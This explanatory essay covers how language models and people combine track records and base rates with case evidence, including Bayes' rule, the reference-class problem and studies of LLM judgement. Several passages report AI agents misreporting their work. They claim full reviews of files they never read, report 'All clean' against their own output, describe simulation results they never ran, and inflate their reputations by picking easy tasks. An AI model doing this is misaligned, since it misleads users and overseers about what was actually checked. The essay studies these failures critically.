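# When language models let track record and similarity stand in for checking the case

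## Track record, similarity and evidence about the case

Language models now review code, grade answers and decide whether to act on what other programs report. In each of these jobs, a model can examine the work itself. It can also draw on general knowledge about cases of the same kind, such as who produced the work, how well that source has done before and what the work resembles.

Suppose a model maintains a software project, and a contributor submits a patch (a proposed change to the code). Of the contributor's 200 earlier patches, 190 were sound. The model reads the description, glances at the changed lines, and approves the patch without running anything.

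The approval is probably right, since approvals like it will be right nineteen times out of twenty if the record is any guide. But the decision hardly depended on the patch itself, because a faulty patch from the same person with the same description would also have been approved.

Human reviewers also consider who wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, respondents reported putting less emphasis on an author's track record when the patch came from an AI. About 61% said they wanted more evidence for such patches. The share who said they would block approval while doubts remained rose from 19.4% for human-written patches to 43.9% for AI-written ones. These are self-reports, which may differ from what reviewers do in practice.

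### Terms

The model in the example is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores, compares or approves the work of people or other models. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the judge's verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being judged and C is the context the operator supplies with it. The judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training. That may not be enough to judge a code patch, one of the survey's examples, because it may take a test run to find out whether the patch works. When x and C lack a fact that the verdict needs, the judge relies on what it learned in training. An *agent* is a language model that acts in several steps, using tools or working with other models, so a judge that is also an agent can gather its own evidence.

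A *reference class* is a group of cases in which someone places the present case, in order to judge it by the group's known frequencies. The *base rate* is how often something is true in that class, regardless of the details of the present case. A *track record* is the past results of a particular source, such as a person, an agent or a tool, so it gives a base rate for that source. Judging by similarity also, in effect, uses a reference class. A model that approves a patch because it looks like one that passed last week is placing it in a class of similar patches, usually without knowing how often such patches fail.

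*Case-specific evidence* is information that comes from examining the present case, for instance by reading the code, running the test or comparing the two documents. *Verification* is a check of the present case whose result depends on whether the claim about that case is true. Much of what looks like checking does not meet this condition. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes language-model agents in a simulated market that sometimes looked up current stock levels just before claiming that a transfer of goods had taken place. Current stock levels cannot establish whether a past transfer happened. Such a lookup came immediately before 51.4% of the false transfer claims and 15.9% of the true ones.

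*Substitution*, finally, means giving a verdict based on track record, base rate or similarity when someone asked for a check and one was possible. A model instructed to estimate from history alone is doing its job, and so is one that cannot open the file and says so. The patch reviewer could read the code, so if its task was to review that code, its verdict was a substitution.

### How much a record is worth

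Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a record with the result of a check. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the patch is faulty. The contributor's fault rate is 5%, so the odds before any check are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose the reviewer's check catches 90% of faulty patches and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A flag is nine times as probable from a faulty patch as from a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the initial odds by 9 gives 9 to 19, so a flagged patch has a 9/28, or 32%, probability of being faulty.

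Counting patches gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 patches from this contributor, 50 are faulty and the check flags 45 of them. The other 950 are sound and it flags 95 of those. That makes 140 flags, of which 45 are correct. (The cab problem, a standard test of how people combine a base rate with a witness's report, has the same structure.)

An unknown contributor's patches are faulty half the time, so the odds of a fault start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. The same flag therefore warrants very different conclusions about the two contributors. With a near-perfect check, which catches 99.9% of faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound patches, the likelihood ratio is 999, and the conclusions about the two contributors are almost the same.

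| Probability that the patch is faulty | Trusted contributor | Unknown contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 5% | 50% |
| Ordinary check flags it | 32% | 90% |
| Ordinary check passes it | 0.6% | 10% |
| Near-perfect check flags it | 98% | 99.9% |

A track record is real evidence. An unknown contributor's patch that has passed the ordinary check is still twice as likely to be faulty as a trusted contributor's unchecked patch. The record favours the trusted contributor by the same factor, 19, whichever check the reviewer runs, but it affects the final answer less when the check is more accurate. After a flag from the ordinary check, the probability that the patch is faulty differs between the two contributors by 58 percentage points. After a flag from the near-perfect check, it differs by less than two.

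This assumes that the check has the same error rates for every author, but a reviewer who knows the author may be more lenient. Suppose that when a trusted name is attached, the reviewer catches only 45% of faulty patches and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The reviewer might object less readily or be worse at telling sound patches from faulty ones. A patch that passes then has a 3% chance of being faulty, compared with 0.6% if the review had been even-handed.

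In the extreme case, a reviewer approves everything the trusted contributor sends. Approval is then equally probable for faulty and sound patches, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19. This is more or less what happened in the opening example. The model's approval added no information beyond the record, so a project manager who has seen the record and treats the approval as further support counts the same two hundred patches twice.

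### When skipping the check is reasonable

Checking takes time and money, and nobody can check everything. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes code review as relying on technical, social and historical signals, and examines how reviewers use them to decide which AI-written changes to put effort into and which to defer.

A simple rule covers the choice. Let p be the probability that the patch is faulty, d the share of faults the check catches, L the loss if a faulty patch goes in, and c the cost of the check, including the time that goes on false alarms. The check is worth making when

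p × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. A check that costs $20 and catches 90% of faults is worth running on the trusted contributor's work if a fault would cost more than about $444, and on the unknown contributor's work if it would cost more than about $44. It is therefore sensible to skip the check when the trusted contributor corrects a help page, but probably not when they change the code that charges customers' cards, however good their record.

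*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks from one agent or person to another, sets out much the same policy without the formula. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the delegator's own degree of belief that the agent will carry out a particular task as intended. A delegator with more trust can do less monitoring and verification. How much checking a task needs also depends on how bad a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how hard the result is to verify. In the rule, a failure that is severe or hard to undo raises L, and an easy test lowers c.

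If a model can review a short patch for five cents instead of $20, the break-even loss for the trusted contributor drops to about a dollar. Much of the case for relying on records is that human review is expensive, so the case weakens as checking gets cheaper. The rule also needs a current value of p, the fault rate, and a project that stops checking a trusted contributor no longer learns whether that rate is still 5%.

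### Reporting a check that did not happen

A model can have good reason to skip a check and still report falsely on what it did. If the model approved the patch on the contributor's record without running the tests, it could say so, or it could write that it reviewed the patch and found no problems. The second message is a *false assurance*, an untrue statement that someone has checked something or that it is safe. A reader who believes it and assumes the model did the ordinary check will put the chance of a fault at 0.6% when it is really 5%.

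In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson explains why this is wrong even when the speaker has excellent odds. Alfred knows that his friend Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so he can rightly be 95% confident that Bert will lose. But if he tells Bert "I know you are going to lose" and Bert throws the tickets away, Alfred has done something wrong, whether or not Bert would have won. Bert already knew the odds. Saying "I know" implies that Alfred has some further ground, and it invites Bert to rely on what he says. Alfred could have said that a loss was highly probable. For Thomson, the duty to make sure grows with what the hearer stands to lose. Someone who remembers putting cold chicken in the icebox this morning may say that it is there, but if a mistake would be terrible, they ought to get up and look.

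Current agents often fail to meet this standard. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight systems, on file-review tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for a task fit in each model's context window, and a file counted as read if just one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even so, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

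Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. They probably missed the defects because they left files unread, and their claim hid this from the user. The tasks didn't involve any contributor's history, so the result doesn't show what the models relied on instead of reading. It does show that a model's claim to have checked something is weak evidence that it did.

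*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report state what the agent's actions establish and list pending checks separately. In one case in the paper, an agent's output contained the words "No fixes applied" and the agent reported "All clean." The output showed only that a run had finished, and a run can finish with any number of errors.

### Which class does the case belong to?

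The 5% in the example came from counting all of one person's patches, but the patch also belongs to other classes. Suppose it changes the payment code, and two of the same contributor's eight previous patches to that code were faulty. The base rate is then 25%, and if the ordinary check flags the patch, the probability that it is faulty is 75%, compared with 32% when all the contributor's patches are counted. Other classes, such as long patches or patches written in a hurry before a release, would give different figures.

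Bayes' rule doesn't determine which reference class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it troubles every major account of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. Narrow classes hold few cases, which limits the natural advice to use the narrowest class available. The narrowest of all contains only this patch, so it provides no frequency. Two faults in eight is weak evidence, because a contributor with a true fault rate of 5% would do at least that badly about 6% of the time by chance.

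An agent can also exploit the choice of class. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record would be correct but would poorly predict its performance on a hard task. An accurate check makes the choice of class matter less, just as it makes the record matter less. With the near-perfect check, a flag implies a probability of 98% for the wide class and 99.7% for the narrow one.

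### Whether statistics alone can justify a verdict

Even when the reference class is settled, many lawyers and philosophers doubt that a frequency can justify a verdict on an individual. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss two standard cases. In the gatecrasher case, a thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. The odds are 99 to 1 that John, one of the attendees, got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to convict him on that figure alone. In the blue-bus case, a bus causes harm. A court may find against the Blue Bus Company if a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the company's. The court typically will not do so if the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of local buses, although the probability is the same.

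Thomson, whose version of the case uses taxis, attributes the difference to causation. The taxi's colour would explain why it looked that colour to the witness, but not why the company has its share of the traffic. She argues that without such a causal link, a jury that reaches the right verdict is lucky. Enoch and colleagues instead use a counterfactual test they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it a Blue Bus bus, but the market share would have been the same.

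A track record arguably has the causal link that market share lacks, because the contributor's skill helps to explain both the earlier sound patches and a sound patch today. But it fails the sensitivity test, because the two hundred earlier patches would look no different if today's were faulty. Of the two accounts, sensitivity is more useful to a reviewer, and it is close to the likelihood ratio. An approval that would have come whether or not the patch was sound is insensitive and has a ratio of 1.

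Neither account has won general agreement. Blome-Tillmann (2015), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both and objects that, on either account, a court cannot convict an innocent person without someone being at fault. Enoch and colleagues doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They argue that people choosing a legal system for their children should prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people over one with better epistemic credentials. They also accept that statistics can justify action, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. They argue for treating statistical evidence with suspicion in court because of its effect on incentives. If John will lose his case whether or not he bought a ticket, he has no legal incentive to buy one.

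Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, defends verdicts based on statistics alone, at least in some civil cases. In one of his examples, labourers developed mesothelioma after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Medical opinion at the time held that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could show which employer's fibre it was. In another, doctors gave pregnant women DES, a drug that caused cancers in their daughters, and some thirty years later the daughters could not establish which company had made the tablets. Requiring individual evidence would have left every victim without compensation, so courts accepted statistics on the risk from each exposure in the asbestos cases and on market share in the DES cases. Ross thinks the courts were right, and would extend the reasoning to the blue bus case.

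But his argument applies only where individual evidence is impossible to get, and anyone with better evidence can rebut the statistics. He adds that a party who could reasonably have prevented the gap in the evidence should bear some of the consequences, such as a bus company that could have fitted trackers and chose not to. A model reviewing a patch seldom lacks individual evidence as those courts do, because it can read the changed lines and usually run the tests.

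## How people and language models weigh base rates against case evidence

Psychologists began testing people's judgements against Bayes' rule in the 1960s, and researchers now give language models many of the same problems. People err by ignoring the base rate in some experiments and by hardly moving away from it in others.

### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. Some participants heard that the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the rest heard the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was a careful and ambitious father of four who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry,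 sailing and mathematical puzzles.

The comparison between the two groups works even though nobody knows exactly how strongly an interest in mathematical puzzles suggests engineering, because the likelihood ratio of Jack's description is the same for both groups and cancels out. Before reading the description, the odds that Jack is an engineer are 70 to 30 for one group and 30 to 70 for the other. The first group's final odds should therefore be about 5.4 times the second group's, whatever the description says. But the two groups gave almost the same answers, which averaged 55% and 50%.

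Participants used the base rate when they had no description. But when the description had no bearing on either profession, they typically answered 50% whichever group they were in, so even irrelevant information led them to ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how closely Jack resembles a typical engineer and report that resemblance as a probability, a habit they called representativeness.

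The same two psychologists devised the cab problem. A cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue, and tests show that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

Before the witness's report, the odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and mistake 17 of the 85 Green cabs for Blue, so only 12 of the 29 reports of a Blue cab would be right. The cab was probably Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. Most people put the probability that it was Blue at 80%, which is the witness's accuracy.

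People do better when the base rate suggests a cause. In another version of the problem, the two companies have the same number of cabs, but Green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is identical, but the median answer falls to 60%, presumably because participants conclude that Green drivers are reckless. Maya Bar-Hillel, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1980), argued that people ignore a base rate when it seems less relevant than the other information they have.

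Base-rate neglect is the opposite error to letting a track record stand in for a check. When the ordinary check flags one of the trusted contributor's patches, the probability of a fault is 32%. A reviewer who ignores the contributor's record will say 90%, and one who relies only on the record will say 5%. Telling the second reviewer to disregard the record would lead them to make the first reviewer's error.

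### Conservatism, and how general neglect is

Before the experiments on base-rate neglect, psychologists thought people made the opposite error, giving too little weight to new evidence. Ward Edwards described this in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). In one example, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips, replacing each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

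Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Four more red chips than blue multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the probability is 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. Edwards estimated that people needed between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

Conservatism can come from giving too much weight to the prior or too little to the evidence. With the two bags, it has to be mostly the latter, because the odds start at 1 to 1 and the prior favours neither bag, however much weight it gets.

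The effect also appears when people learn about AI systems. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction as they saw it succeed and fail, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. A user who updates this slowly continues to distrust a tool for some time after it has improved.

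Jonathan Koehler's *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) is the best-known critique of the idea that people generally neglect base rates. Koehler reviewed the experiments and found that people rarely ignore base rates altogether. People use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem gives frequencies, and when the evidence about the individual case is weak. A laboratory puzzle that states the base rate as a percentage in a single sentence comes close to the conditions in which people use it least.

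Koehler also questioned whether neglect is always an error. The 41% answer to the cab problem assumes that the cab in the accident was a random draw from all the city's cabs. If Blue cabs do most of the night driving, or work mainly in the area where the accident happened, 15% is the wrong prior. This is the reference-class problem again, and participants may be right to distrust the given figure. The objection applies less to the engineer and lawyer results, because the experimenters told participants that the descriptions were drawn at random.

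Later work supports parts of both positions. In *On the Generality and Cognitive Basis of Base-Rate Neglect*, Stengård, Juslin, Hahn and van den Berg (2022) tested people on a much wider range of problems than the usual ones, which tend to combine a very rare condition with a very accurate test. They found neglect across the range. However, one group of participants almost entirely ignored the base rate and the other almost entirely accounted for it, so an average of the two would describe hardly anyone.

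Probabilities are easier to follow when a problem gives them as counts of people, which psychologists call *natural frequencies*, instead of percentages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses breast-cancer screening as an example. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, yet physicians often give the 80% detection rate as the answer. In counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 test positive, so 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer.

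Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this format in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Participants reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with ordinary probabilities and about 46% of the time with natural frequencies, which is still less than half. The counts of 8 and 99 already reflect the sizes of the two groups, so the reader only has to add and divide. Percentages such as 80% and 90% don't include group size, so the reader also has to factor in the base rate.

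### A second base rate

All these experiments concern one base rate, the frequency of the outcome. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that someone learning from experience must also correct for the frequency of the *cue*, the sign that is supposed to predict the outcome. Psychologists have long known that people overrate common cues, but have studied this separately, as the cue-density effect.

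Suppose that 30 of a project's last 100 patches were faulty. One automated warning went off for 24 patches, 18 of them faulty. Another went off for 8 patches, 6 of them faulty. Each warning was right 75% of the time, so they are equally reliable. But a reviewer who judges a warning by how many times it coincided with a fault will remember 18 cases for the first and only 6 for the second.

Shavit's equation has a separate weight for each correction:

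Ĵ = γ [log s + ρₚᵣ log P(O) − ρₑᵥ log P(C)]

Ĵ is how strongly the person judges that cue C predicts outcome O, and γ is a positive scaling factor. s is how often the cue is present when the outcome occurs, P(O) is the base rate of the outcome, and P(C) is the base rate of the cue. The weights ρₚᵣ and ρₑᵥ show how fully the person corrects for P(O) and P(C) respectively, from 0 for no correction to 1 for a full one. When both are 1, the expression in brackets is the logarithm of P(O | C), the correct probability of the outcome given the cue. In classic base-rate neglect ρₚᵣ is below 1, and in the cue-density effect ρₑᵥ is below 1.

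For the more frequent warning, s is 18/30, or 0.6, and full correction gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.24 = 0.75. The rarer warning also comes out at 0.75. If the reviewer makes no correction for the cue, the scores are 0.18 and 0.06. In earlier research on how people judge such links, the best of 41 models was a rule that corresponds to setting both weights to one half. That gives 0.67 and 0.39, which are closer to the truth but still favour the more frequent warning.

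Shavit discusses an experiment designed to work against the effect. The outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time, yet participants who saw the frequent cue expected the outcome more.

The equation also implies that some tests can't detect this error. Suppose a reviewer has to call a flagged patch either faulty or sound. Both options involve the same warning, so the P(C) term cancels when the reviewer compares them:

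Ĵ₁ − Ĵ₀ = γ [log(s / s′) + ρₚᵣ log(P(O) / (1 − P(O)))]

The term s′ is how often the warning goes off for sound patches. When γ and ρₚᵣ both equal 1, this is the log-odds form of Bayes' rule. A series of pass-or-fail verdicts can therefore show whether a reviewer neglects the fault rate, but only ratings, or comparisons between different warnings, can show whether they overrate common warnings. Shavit's account is about human learners, and its main prediction, that the two weights can vary independently, is still untested.

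### Textbook problems and remembered answers

By the end of 2024, leading language models could solve textbook problems of this kind. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) gave fifteen models problems taken from research on people, and each problem included all the necessary numbers. The strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than people. Weaker models often misunderstood the question or made arithmetic mistakes.

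Li and Rui then tried a version of the engineer and lawyer study. They told a model that a sample contained 75 computer-science professors and 25 humanities professors, or the reverse, gave it a description of one professor, Jason, and asked for the probability that he was a computer scientist. As in the original, the description's likelihood ratio cancels out, so the odds under the high base rate should be 9 times the odds under the low one. The table compares GPT-4o's average answers with pooled human results from the original study and its replications, which used base rates of 70% and 30%.

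| Description | GPT-4o, high and low base rate | Ratio of odds (correct: 9) | People, high and low base rate | Ratio of odds (correct: 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits neither profession | 75% and 25% | 9 | 63% and 43% | 2.3 |
| Fits a computer scientist or engineer | 78% and 74% | 1.3 | 81% and 67% | 2.0 |
| Fits a humanities scholar or lawyer | 24% and 24% | 1.0 | 32% and 19% | 2.0 |

The pooled human answers support Koehler, since people made some use of the base rate in every row. GPT-4o was more extreme, using the base rate perfectly when the description was uninformative and almost ignoring it when the description fitted a stereotype. The other five models tested also gave the base rate too little weight when the description fitted a stereotype. Small changes in wording could remove this problem. For example, asking a model to "compute" the probability instead of to "indicate" it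 could be enough to make it work through Bayes' rule.

When the prompt left out the base rate, rewording helped less. Li and Rui described a graduate student, Adam, who sounded like an agricultural or veterinary scientist, and asked models how likely he was to be studying each of three subjects. The models' answers closely followed how much Adam resembled a typical student of each subject, and tended to be higher for subjects with fewer students. Asked separately, GPT-4o put the share of students in agricultural and veterinary science at 2% to 4%. While judging Adam, it put the share at 10% to 30%, so even correct use of Bayes' rule would have given the wrong result.

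Li and Rui suspect that models do well on textbook problems because they have memorised many similar exercises and their solutions. An experiment on a more recent system shows that results on a famous problem can be misleading. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested whether Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, follows the conjunction rule, which states that two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. In the original problem, people tend to think a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. Jev answered this problem correctly in all 500 trials, but it answered an adapted version incorrectly in all 500 trials, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further problems of this type, it broke the rule in 54% of its 15,000 responses.

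The same caution applies to the cab problem, although it tests the use of base rates rather than the conjunction rule. A model would give the correct answer, 41%, whether it had memorised it or worked it out, so the answer does little to show which it did. Changing the numbers helps to distinguish the two, as does changing the story so that the problem is harder to recognise.

Some newer models make the opposite error on the engineer problem. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, asked models to answer as if they were particular survey respondents. All the models gave lower probabilities with 30 engineers than with 70, as they should. But DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 2.5 Max often repeated the stated base rate, ignoring the description. They may have overcorrected because the problem is a famous puzzle about base rates, but the study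 did not test this.

### Models that condemn base-rate judgements

A model that judges other people's work needs to use base rates soundly and recognise when others do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026) reports five experiments on whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by then, can do both. The experiments repeat a 2019 study in which people used the proportions of men and women in a profession to judge who was likely to belong to it, then condemned someone else for doing the same.

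The first experiment tested the models' own reasoning. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then revised its estimate after being told that one of them had recently performed surgery. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what the revised estimate should have been. Both models came close to the calculated value. But while people allowed that a few nurses might perform surgery, the models put the share at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials, and so treated surgery as proof that the person was the doctor.

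Three pilot experiments tested how the models rated others. In the first, "Person X" said that of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated Person X below the midpoint for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The second pilot used butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People were more forgiving about these jobs, but the models rated Person X significantly below the midpoint for all three. In the third, the models could give away up to 30 cents. Claude gave Person X nothing, but gave 15 cents to someone who thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about the same amount to both.

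The last experiment combined the two tasks in one conversation. The model first estimated whether a man or a woman was an airline pilot, answered some unrelated questions, and then rated Person X's statement about the doctors. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median human ratings were 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item, and Claude's was 1. Claude rated both fairness and justness 1 in all 840 of its sessions.

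Vitali and Banaji see this as hypocrisy, but the doctor scenario is a weak test of it. In the first experiment, the models had estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against the human participants, who thought some nurses do perform surgery. It is also stronger in the second pilot, where the base rate should matter because plenty of people who carve a pig or pour concrete do not do it for a living.

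The results also concern gender, which developers probably train models to handle especially carefully, so the results may not carry over to fault rates in software. Still, they show that an LLM judge can use a base rate in its own estimate and give a low score to someone else's answer that uses one.

### Too much movement and too little

When new evidence arrives, a model can move too far from what it believed or not far enough. Recent studies have found both.

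Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, search for the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction in seven published datasets. In each round, a model proposed a batch of experiments, saw the results and proposed another batch. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They had a second language model read the reasoning of the model being tested and judge how probable it thought each option was, and they inferred which options it favoured from the batch it proposed. The two estimates agreed fairly well.

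Akke and colleagues had no exact correct answer to compare these beliefs with, so they used a general property of rational belief. If you expect the next result to raise your estimate, you should have raised it already. You therefore can't predict the direction of a rational agent's next revision from its current beliefs. They calculated two statistics that should be zero for such an agent. The first is how far beliefs moved beyond what the fall in uncertainty would justify, and the second is the slope of the revisions against the earlier beliefs. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when a model discards its earlier beliefs.

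All five models overreacted on both measures. Their beliefs changed most after the first batch of results, which suggests that they discarded most of their earlier beliefs. Consistent with this, background chemical knowledge did not reliably help them. Giving the models real names and chemical descriptions saved about one batch of experiments on average, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true benefit could be zero.

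Noise in the belief estimates can make even a rational agent appear to overreact, and the researchers corrected for this. The models also overreacted when the prompt contained no chemical information, which left them little prior knowledge to undervalue. They may be reading too much into a few results more than undervaluing what they already know.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found the opposite in *DERELAB*. Their test gives a model general rules about invented things, such as that one kind of thing normally has a certain property, and asks whether a particular example has that property. The test then adds new facts one at a time. Some support the current conclusion and others defeat it, for instance by revealing an exception. The rules determine the correct answer at each step, and the made-up words prevent the model from relying on what it knows about the world.

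On these problems about rules and exceptions, most models handled facts that supported a conclusion much better than facts that defeated it. When GPT-5.1 had answered yes and a new fact defeated that answer, it correctly changed the answer in only 3.5% of cases. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but revised the conclusion itself in only 20.3% of cases.

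When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, it was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones. When it reasoned first, the gap was under one point. But GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, also had a gap of 67 points, so reasoning does not always close the gap. On a second type of problem, in which members inherit properties from their categories, GPT-5-mini had almost no gap and GPT-5.1's fell from 94 points to 25.

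These findings are compatible because "prior" means general knowledge from training in the biochemical study, but in DERELAB it means the answer the model has just given, which involves no base rate. The evidence also differs in strength. A handful of noisy measurements should change a belief only a little, while an explicit exception should overturn it. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and the two model studies fit that pattern. Models may also stay close to whatever is already in the conversation, whether that is a table of results or their own last answer. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

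### Explicit and implicit numbers in current models

Models have steadily improved at problems that supply the numbers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models revised their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule than smaller ones did. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models approximated the rule well by default, but all of them deviated from it somewhat, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

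By late 2026, the main question was whether the model reasoned before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and gave models the prior probability of each, the likely results of six possible experiments, and the results so far. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models they tested ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning, the newer models were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. Most remaining errors were in arithmetic.

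A harder version had no exact formula and needed a computer simulation. Models recognised this without prompting, but when they could not run code, they sometimes reported the output of a simulation they had never run. Coding agents give the same kind of false assurance about files they have not read. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal reasoner.

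The most recent test, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, November 2026), covers two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It gave models a prior of 25%, 50% or 75% and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source could be independent, partly dependent or exact copies, and the prompt explained which. Starting from a prior of 25%, three independent reports in favour should raise the probability to 68%, but three copies should raise it to only 38%, because they count as one report.

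Opus 5.5 and Sol, both on a low reasoning setting, gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. When three agreeing reports came from the same source and were partly dependent, they should have counted as 1.702 independent reports. Opus counted them as 1.700 and Sol as 1.702.

Two cheaper models, running without reasoning, made errors similar to people's. GPT-6 Luna was conservative. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 2, which is about 28% of the warranted change on a logarithmic scale. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight and treated three copies of a report almost like three independent reports. Because these models are also smaller, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

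An instruction meant to help can also make an accurate model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told the models to count only the first report from each source, and Opus and Sol did exactly that. When the reports were independent, this meant ignoring good evidence, and their answers were off by about 21 percentage points in a typical case.

Even frontier models with reasoning make mistakes when they have to work out the frequencies themselves. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a list of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome. The models then estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case and, separately, chose an action given how bad each kind of mistake would be. With no features, the task is just to count how often the outcome occurred. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1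 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with reasoning, made perfect decisions with zero or one feature. With five features, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 made worse decisions, mainly because their probability estimates were inaccurate.

Some of the models' error came from their choice of reference class. In these data, the probability depended only on how many features a case had, so the right class was all cases with the same number. The models' errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored them against the frequency among cases with exactly the same features, which suggests the models were using that narrower class. For a case with two of the five features, the list contained 50 examples with the same number of features but only about five with the same two, too few for a reliable estimate. The prompt didn't specify which class to use, so the narrower one was a reasonable guess, though it made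 the estimates less accurate.

GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that fitted the probability and the stated costs only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied the correct probability. A model like this could estimate a patch's fault rate correctly and still make the wrong decision about whether to check the patch.

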